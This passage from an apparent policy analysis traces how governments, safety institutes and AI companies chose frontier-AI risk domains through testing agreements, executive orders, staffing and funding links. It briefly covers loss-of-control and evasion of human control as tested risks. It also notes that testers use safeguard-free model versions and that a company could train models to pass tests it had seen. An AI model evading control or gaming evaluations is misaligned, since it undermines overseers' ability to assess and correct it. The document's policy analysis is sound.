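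Politicians made the clearest objection to the domains. Zoe Lofgren, one of eight California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, argued that the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

The companies' silence about the list does not prove that they thought it was correct. A developer would find it awkward to argue in public that help with a biological weapon should not count as catastrophic, especially when its own framework says otherwise. A short list of extreme events is also cheaper to comply with than rules on bias, privacy or employment, which affect ordinary products. The companies' lobbying would look much the same whether they accepted the domains because they agreed with them or because it was convenient.

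### Federal proposals

Congress has considered several approaches but has not settled on one. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy assess the likelihood of adverse events, including loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this could include a customer service chatbot that gives medical advice. SB 53 counts evasion of control as catastrophic only if it could contribute to casualties or damage on the scale the law sets. Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control in policy or research, and warned that false alarms could make people sceptical of the real danger.

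*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation before certain models are deployed. Its main concern is discrimination, which the EU's drafters demoted. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to the Californian model, with transparency and assessment frameworks as well as security testing.

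President Trump's order of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities. It instructs agencies to develop classified tests and to use a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Biden's definition also included CBRN weapons and the evasion of human control. Developers may decline the review, and outsiders cannot compare the classified tests with the companies' published thresholds.

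The administration has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. At least for cyber risks, federal officials restricted a model without waiting for Congress to define the risk.

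## Who decides what government testers look for?

Government testers write their own tests, but companies decide whether they get access to unreleased models, and politicians set their remit and budget. The testers' published results on American models cover much the same dangers as the companies' frameworks. This overlap would be stronger evidence of independent agreement if the testers could test any model and publish whatever they found.

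### How a testing agreement works

A testing agreement gives a safety institute access to a company's models, usually before public release. Governments and companies first agreed on the idea at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists the parties as ten countries, the EU, and companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, was not a party.

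The British institute was slow to gain access to companies' models. Politico reported in spring 2024 that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let it test their next models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that the company's main relationship was with the American institute.

The American institute signed its own agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their release, do research with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

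In May 2026 the centre also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre and its earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often give testers versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and testers may work in classified settings.

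| Question | US centre | British institute | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | No | No | No |
| When do testers get the model? | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Who chooses the tests? | The centre, under directives from the Commerce Secretary | The institute, after consulting industry and academics | National security agencies, using a classified benchmark |
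| What does the public see? | Some results until 2026; the 2024 agreements promised none | A selection of results | Neither the benchmark nor the framework |

British officials have explained most fully what good testing requires. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff asked for:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and the ability to turn other safeguards off
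- a way to train the model further on tasks that the testers choose
- regular talks with the company's own evaluators, including the results of their tests
- enough time before release
- guarantees that the company will not log what the testers type

A company that kept the testers' prompts could work out what the tests were and train its next model to pass them. The company can grant or refuse every item on this list.

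The time available determines which questions testers can answer. The institute planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Testing with some manual work takes one to two weeks. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include studies that compare people who use the model with people who don't. Those studies give the most direct evidence on whether a model helps a novice, but testers can't run them if they have only a short time.

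To protect its choice of tests, the institute writes them and a draft of the report before it receives the model. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and gives each company and each test a code name. It publishes some results but withholds those that are commercially or nationally sensitive. The company still decides whether to release the model.

### How the testers chose their domains

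The UK AI Safety Institute set its first agenda in February 2024. It began with the three risk areas in the government's Bletchley discussion paper, but placed loss of control under the heading of autonomous systems. It then set priorities through "engagement across industry and academia", according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Within misuse, it chose chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. Companies therefore had a say in the agenda, though the institute did not record how much any company changed it.

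The institute also limited itself to risks that it had the skills to study or could find a partner to help with. It worked with the security firm Trail of Bits on a cyber study. For its demonstrations of autonomous systems at Bletchley, it drew on METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, three organisations that study AI risk. METR had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, so on autonomy the government and the companies were partly relying on the same specialists. They still were a year later, when Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* listed METR as a third outside assessor of a Claude model that the American and British institutes were testing.

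The institute later described its criteria differently. It looked for the greatest potential harm, using the interim version of the international scientific report that Bengio led. It also favoured areas where government had special expertise and would not duplicate others' work. Avoiding duplication should steer testers away from the risks on the companies' lists. By the time it wrote this, the institute had added criminal misuse and social destabilisation, which few company frameworks cover.

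Three published evaluations show what testers chose in practice.

| Model and testers | Domains in the published results | The developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US and UK, 2024 | Biology; cyber; software and AI development; strength of safeguards | Thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI R&D; cyber operations under study |
| OpenAI o1, US and UK, 2024 | Biology; cyber; software and AI development | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy |
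| DeepSeek V4, US only, 2026 | Cyber; software engineering; natural sciences; abstract reasoning; mathematics | Not among the twelve that METR compared |

The institutes tested the first two models in nearly the same domains, although the companies' frameworks differed. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion and Anthropic's did not, but the institutes published nothing on persuasion for either model. They evidently worked from their own list rather than each developer's. That list was close to the set of domains both frameworks covered, so it is hard to tell whether the institutes chose it independently.

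AI R&D offers a better clue, because American testers took up the subject before the president publicly told them to. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The American memorandum on automated AI research came out two days later. The American testers may have known what the memorandum would say. They could also have taken the idea from company policies or from their British partners, who had put models that create "more capable AI models than themselves" on their agenda in February.

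Many of the individual tests came from public sources or the institutes themselves, rather than from companies or intelligence agencies. For o1's cyber evaluation, the American institute used 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from public hacking contests. It used a public set of machine-learning tasks to test o1's AI development skills. The British institute relied more on its own material, and 32 of its 47 cyber challenges were private.

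US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned that their results did not show whether o1 was safe or fit for release. They compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic and did not judge whether it had crossed a threshold. In both cases the developer interpreted the results under a framework it had written.

The list of what government testers look for changes when no company has to agree to the tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4, so testers need no permission to study it. CAISI, as the US centre was then called, compared V4 with American models in five domains, of which only cyber is a usual heading in company frameworks. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. This choice of domains follows from the centre's remit, which includes assessing "the state of international AI competition" and foreign influence through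 adversaries' AI, as CAISI explained in an earlier DeepSeek report. These tests show the government's own priorities, which are as much about who is ahead in AI as about catastrophe.

British testers have also kept looking at cyberattacks, which Anthropic has dropped from its framework. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked AI cyber abilities since 2023, and in spring 2026 its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered only those abilities.

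### What each side brings to the tests

Companies learn about their models before government testers do, and know them better. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This help improves the tests but ties the testers' results more closely to the developer's. If testers use a company's own results to calibrate their biology tests, as the institute hoped to do, any later agreement between their results and the company's will be partly due to the calibration.

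The model version a company provides can also affect test results. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around these faults in the limited time they had, but cautioned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

Some partnerships go beyond testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) set out cooperation between the company and the British science ministry, which includes the UK AI Security Institute. Under a related research agreement, the institute and Google DeepMind will share data and ideas and publish together. The institute learns things this way that it couldn't learn from outside, but it may find it harder to criticise a company it publishes with.

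Governments have knowledge that companies lack. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive information. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that secret. For the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of the model's hacking attempts and advised on how realistic the tasks were. The US centre now has a standing group, the TRAINS Taskforce, of such experts from across government.

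Outsiders see little of this work. The British institute withheld its biology findings on the upgraded Sonnet, and the only biology results in the o1 report are American. The published results are not enough to tell whether officials reached their own view of the biological danger using information that no company had, or found roughly what the companies found.

Companies and governments also have some power over each other. Companies can refuse to give testers access to their models, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to in May 2024 (Computer Weekly, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*). The British government could make testing mandatory, and in 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

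In June 2026, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. The government then worked with the company on security before the models became available again, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Rival companies that saw this may not regard the government's next request for access to their models as entirely voluntary.

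### A threshold the public cannot see

President Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, gave national security agencies the leading part in testing for cyber risk. Under Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Several agencies, including the NSA and CISA, develop a classified benchmark of AI cyber capabilities and determine a threshold.
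2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defence of critical infrastructure.

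The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how officials assessed its model while the public does not. NIST, the parent body of the civilian testing centre, is only one of the bodies the agencies must consult.

Even that role was a late addition. The May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, among the officials to be consulted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the draft's 90-day window to 14 days, and the signed order set it at 30. The White House abruptly postponed the signing in late May, after it had invited AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved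 AI Executive Order* (2026). The timing suggests that the length of the window was being negotiated, but it doesn't show whose objections decided the matter.

The British institute estimated in 2024 that 14 days would allow automated tests and some manual work, while the deepest tests take several weeks and might barely fit into 30 days. Cyber tests are easier to automate than biological ones, so a short window may limit cyber testing less than biological testing.

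The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August officials reviewed it at the White House with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Forlini reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. Public information about its contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If "national-security risk" is the test, the framework could extend beyond the cyber capabilities named in the order to, for example, biological weapons.

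Companies would reportedly submit models that were nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with access limited even for the companies' own staff. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The US centre can test those models without an agreement, but only after their developers release them.

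Critics objected for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, rejected "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, considered the arrangement effectively a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that had been involved.

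The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower objection, that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside body with the technical skill to catch a mistake checks either step. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as third-party assessors. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

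There is a case for some secrecy, because publishing a threshold would show developers how to stay just below it and might reveal to attackers which abilities the government considers hard to defend against. These reasons support hiding the test questions, but they less clearly support hiding the categories or leaving out a second assessor with a security clearance. The objection therefore seems sound, but the remedy is only partial, because the research centres already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and so would be much more independent of the companies than of the government.

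The secrecy also makes any later agreement between the lists harder to interpret. If several companies adopted similar cyber thresholds next year, an outsider could not tell whether they had copied the classified one, persuaded officials to adopt theirs, or chosen them independently.

### The US centre in November 2026

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the civilian centre, CAISI, had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News. The halt probably came that summer, because the UK AI Security Institute listed among its July items a joint assessment with the centre of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Earlier in 2026 the centre had produced a 21-page assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The 2024 agreements included no promise to publish, so the centre could stop without breaking them.

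Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre remained formally part of the Commerce Department and had no permanent director. Its $10 million a year has to cover American models, foreign models and work on standards. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

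A testing body can be independent of companies but not of politicians, or the reverse. Suppose the centre finds that an American company's new model can break into power grids. If the centre depends on the company, the company may withhold its next model or provide a weaker version. If the centre depends on the White House, an official may hold back the finding because it embarrasses a favoured industry or gets in the way of the race with China. Money from Congress protects against the first danger but not the second.

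The NSA depends little on companies for its knowledge of cyberattacks, but its director answers to the president. The British institute has more money than the US centre and still publishes. It is also part of a ministry, and ministers adjusted its remit in 2025. Both the British institute and the US centre need companies' consent to see an unreleased model.

A testing body that loses its independence from politicians can also lose its independence from companies. Critics of the new reporting line told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Companies would then influence the findings through politicians, even if they never pressured a tester. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Neither prediction had been tested by early November,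 and with no new reports the public had little evidence to judge them by. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

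## How much do shared staff and funders explain?

A small group of researchers and donors has ties to both company frameworks and government lists, but few of their job changes seem to have affected what a list contained. The best-reported exception, though only a partial one, is RAND's work on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Its staff helped draft the order while its chief executive was a trustee of Anthropic.

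Career links prove little by themselves, because few people know how to test frontier models and most of them learned in the same places. Suppose eight in ten qualified candidates have worked for a frontier developer or one of its research partners. A government that hired four people purely on merit would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of hiring at least one person with such a link. A job move therefore matters here only if the person wrote the text of a list or a list changed after they arrived.

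| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | White House | 2021 |
| Jason Matheny | White House | RAND, as chief executive | July 2022 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | British institute | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | British institute | 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | US institute, as head of AI safety | April 2024 |
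| Elizabeth Kelly | US institute, as director | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California's frontier AI working group, as co-leader | Anthropic, as trustee and then as an executive | 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | US centre, as director for a few days | April 2026 |

### From companies to safety institutes

Christiano's appointment looks most like a case of one person bringing a list of risks into government. He had founded ARC, whose small evaluation team tested GPT-4 for self-replication, and had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to FedScoop. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees, and gave up the seat to take the government post. The Commerce Secretary announced his appointment on 16 April 2024 (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024). He was to oversee the design and running of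 tests for abilities relevant to national security (CDO Magazine, *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI's Head of AI Safety*, 2024).

Before his appointment, Christiano co-authored the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which named nine dangerous capabilities, including "AI development". Seven months after his appointment, the institute published results on how well a Claude model could do AI development, a subject that Biden's order had not told companies to report on, so he may have brought the subject with him. But the British institute, which ran those tests jointly with the Americans, had put AI development on its agenda two months before his appointment. Two companies also had it in their frameworks, so Christiano may have made no difference to the choice of subject.

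Christiano cannot have been the source of the institute's other main subjects. Biden's order had named biological weapons and cyberattack more than five months before he arrived. When the Trump administration rewrote the centre's mandate in June 2025, it gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples and did not mention autonomy or AI development, the subjects closest to his own work.

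Leung, at the British institute, had worked on governance at OpenAI and co-written both of the 2023 research papers that listed the risk domains. So one author of the nine-item list went to each institute. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, published a paper together at OpenAI in 2018 on supervising AI systems by having them debate each other. Six years later, Irving and Christiano held senior research posts at the two government institutes, and Anthropic was giving both institutes access to its models.

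The British list does not seem to have come from these former company staff, though. The institute took its first three risk areas from the government's discussion paper of October 2023, before Irving joined and when Leung had been in government for a few months at most. It later added subjects that few company frameworks cover, such as criminal misuse. If former company staff had steered the institute towards their old employers' lists, its list should have become more like theirs.

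Shared staff probably explain more about how the institutes test than about which risks they test for. ARC devised the self-replication tests, and running them well takes people who have run such tests before. But a ministry can take a risk category such as "autonomy" from a public document without hiring anyone.

### From government to companies

Moves from government to companies cannot explain a government list that already existed, although an official who hopes for a job may go easy on a future employer. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US institute in February 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). That August the institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic, and in 2025 Kelly joined the company to work on beneficial uses of AI rather than risk policy. Anthropic's framework has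 since dropped cyberattacks, one of the domains her institute tested, so she doesn't appear to have led the company to adopt the government's list.

Cuéllar's case has attracted more suspicion than the dates justify. He was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he helped lead the California working group, which published its report in June 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose most of the company's directors, in January 2026. According to Anthropic, he later left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of relations with governments.

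The working group also took its risk categories from the international report that Bengio led, and most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk predates the group. Cuéllar could have influenced how strongly the group's report recommended disclosure over heavier duties, which mattered to Anthropic and every other developer. That would be a reason to scrutinize his move, but it would not explain where the categories came from.

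The Trust draws members from the same policy world as the government. Anthropic also appointed Richard Fontaine to it. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Zachary Robinson, another former trustee, runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members work on catastrophic risks. But most of the senior officials who worked on AI under Biden went to universities and think tanks, and only some went to the industry, according to Pirate Wires.

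### Shared money and fellowships

The main shared funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows. A fourth fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal and had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

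The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organisations pay people who work temporarily in government. Many fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains specialists and finds them placements of one or two years. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another organisation the couple run. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, notes that every fellow who finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. This suits donors who want lasting expertise in government, and also means the network grows each year.

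The network also had financial ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

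Critics disagree about what the money was for. Politico's sources feared that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would constrain the companies now. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the companies were using the fellows to entrench themselves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer quoted in Fortune (2025), counted more than $1 billion from a few effective altruist donors for work on existential risk from AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson rejected the charge that the foundation was spreading doom, telling Fortune that scientific and technological progress had "drastically improved human well-being" and that much of the foundation's work was about it.

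If donors had shaped the government lists, their particular concerns should stand out in them. Loss of control is this network's most distinctive concern, but it has received the least recognition in Washington. The American testing mandate does not mention it, and the September 2026 accord covers it only in part.

Shared staff and funders are a more plausible explanation for the attention to AI-assisted biological weapons. Open Philanthropy has separate grant programmes for biosecurity and for AI, and its *Technology Policy Fellowship* sought people to work on emerging technologies, "especially AI and biotechnology". Most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in one of the two. A funder that cares about both fields will pay for a lot of work on their overlap. The money may therefore help to explain why officials treated AI-assisted biological weapons as urgent in 2023, when the evidence was thin.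 Governments were concerned about biological weapons long before that, so the money can't explain the underlying concern.

The fellows in Congress had even less opportunity to write a list, because Congress has passed no law that contains one. Blumenthal co-sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but that was nearly two years after Politico described his fellow from OpenAI, and most such placements would have ended by then.

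According to *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET while serving in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022. Matheny had founded CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

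Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI, so he was well placed to influence the 2023 texts. But the Examiner and others credit him most for the limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which are not a list of risks. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them, so ties like these do not show that a donor dictated anyone's views.

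### RAND and the executive order

Matheny came to RAND with more government experience than most of the people in the table. He had directed the intelligence community's advanced research agency before he founded CSET, according to *Jason Matheny*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site. RAND's part in Executive Order 14110 became public in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the order's safety provisions, including the duty to report test results to the government.

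In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. He also wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions and said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order.

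Both descriptions could be true, since a recommendation can take the form of draft text. It is more useful to ask which words RAND supplied. The four subjects that companies had to report on match the first four in the July 2023 White House commitments, so whoever drafted that clause probably had the July list at hand. The order's other list is in section 3, in the definition of a powerful model, while Politico's account of RAND's work focused on section 4.

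RAND therefore more likely influenced what companies had to do about the risks than which risks the order named. That is still a lot of influence for a private organisation, particularly one whose head was then a trustee of a company the rules would cover. Alstott's recommendations are weaker evidence of this influence because he gave them at a public hearing 41 days before the order, so any official could have adopted them without a private draft.

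The money that Cruz cited is harder to connect to the text. He said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a $10.5 million grant in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The order was signed on 30 October, so drafting must have been well advanced when that grant was made, and the grant can hardly have paid for it. The remaining $5.5 million might have supported some of the staff involved. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, after the order was revoked, which suggests that the donors were backing RAND's research in general.

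Cruz's letter is also odd evidence about the risk categories. His main complaint was that the administration wanted to control speech by treating misinformation as an AI harm, but disinformation appears neither in the order's definition of a powerful model nor among the four subjects companies had to report on.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the US centre, but he lasted only a few days. The department said it had "decided to move in a different direction" while he was still completing his entry formalities, and had selected Chris Fall, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Hill reported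 that the White House pushed him out four days after he started, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

The press accounts are more convincing, because the department gave no other reason and the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. But the department had itself picked a man whose most recent employer was Anthropic, so the objection probably came from the White House and not from the officials who ran the centre.

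Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV, but a Commerce official told Axios that the administration had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had just become director of NIST, also took over Fall's post as acting director.

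The centre's list stayed the same throughout. In June 2026, during Fall's brief tenure, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that the centre's tests focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and traced the programme to the Biden administration. The September accord named the same three areas. If the categories had depended on people with company ties inside the centre, its focus on them should have weakened after Burns left.

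The agency's mandate had named all three areas since June 2025, ten months before Burns was appointed, so a change of director was unlikely to alter them. He was also not in the job long enough to rewrite anything. The episode therefore counts against the idea that company-linked staff kept the categories in place in 2026. It provides almost no evidence about whether such people helped to introduce them in 2023 and 2024, when officials were still deciding what to test for.

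The government rejected a link to one company during a quarrel, not company influence in general. Even during the quarrel, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April. By June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector had helped to reopen contact between the White House and the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

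Other parts of the industry had better access throughout. According to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, only one of the first thirteen appointees to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is to advise Trump on the risks of AI, was a scientist. Its co-chairs were the venture capitalist David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, a former chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg both lobbied Trump in May against signing an executive order on AI.

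Zuckerberg's access also makes the accord a poor test of the personnel explanation. He told reporters that the company leaders had drafted its principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amodei signed it too, five months after the White House had turned away his former employee. An executive who can hand the president a draft over lunch doesn't need a former colleague at the testing centre, so the accord's three categories could have come from the companies, the centre's mandate or both.

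## Where have governments departed from the companies' lists?

Governments have departed from the companies' lists mainly over harms to politics and society. The EU kept manipulation when OpenAI dropped persuasion, and Britain added fraud and child sexual abuse. The Trump administration added Chinese models and "ideological bias", and China listed threats to its social order. Every government still kept biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

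Each departure is some evidence that a government chose for itself, because one that only copied the companies would not have departed from their lists. It doesn't prove careful judgment, because a government can depart for political reasons, without new evidence, or by copying another government.

### Manipulation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The EU Code's first draft lists persuasion and manipulation |
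| 7 February 2025 | OpenAI still lists persuasion, but announces that it is revising its framework |
| March 2025 | The Code's third draft keeps harmful manipulation as one of four risks |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its tracked categories |
| 10 July 2025 | The final Code keeps harmful manipulation |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its framework |
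| May 2026 | OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in a document written for regulators |

The Code's drafters could have copied the category into their first draft from OpenAI, which had tracked persuasion since December 2023. But copying cannot explain why they kept it, since they had almost three months to follow OpenAI's change.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks. The harm must be plausible, severe, either immediate or irreversible, and not already possible with existing tools, and the ability that could cause it must be measurable. In a footnote, OpenAI credited Meta's framework, which left out manipulation, with informing the criteria. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not specify which ones it failed.

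Different definitions of severity may explain the disagreement over persuasion. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A covert campaign that swung an election might cause neither, but it could qualify under the AI Act, which counts serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. OpenAI and the EU could therefore agree about how persuasive a model is and still disagree about whether to list the risk.

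OpenAI still banned the use of its products for political manipulation and investigated influence operations, and it argued that many of the remaining problems with persuasion needed solutions at the level of society. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others criticizing it.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the threshold Google DeepMind added that September built on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. They did not mention the Code, though the company may appear to have been following a government. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed a new set of evaluations, including studies with human participants.

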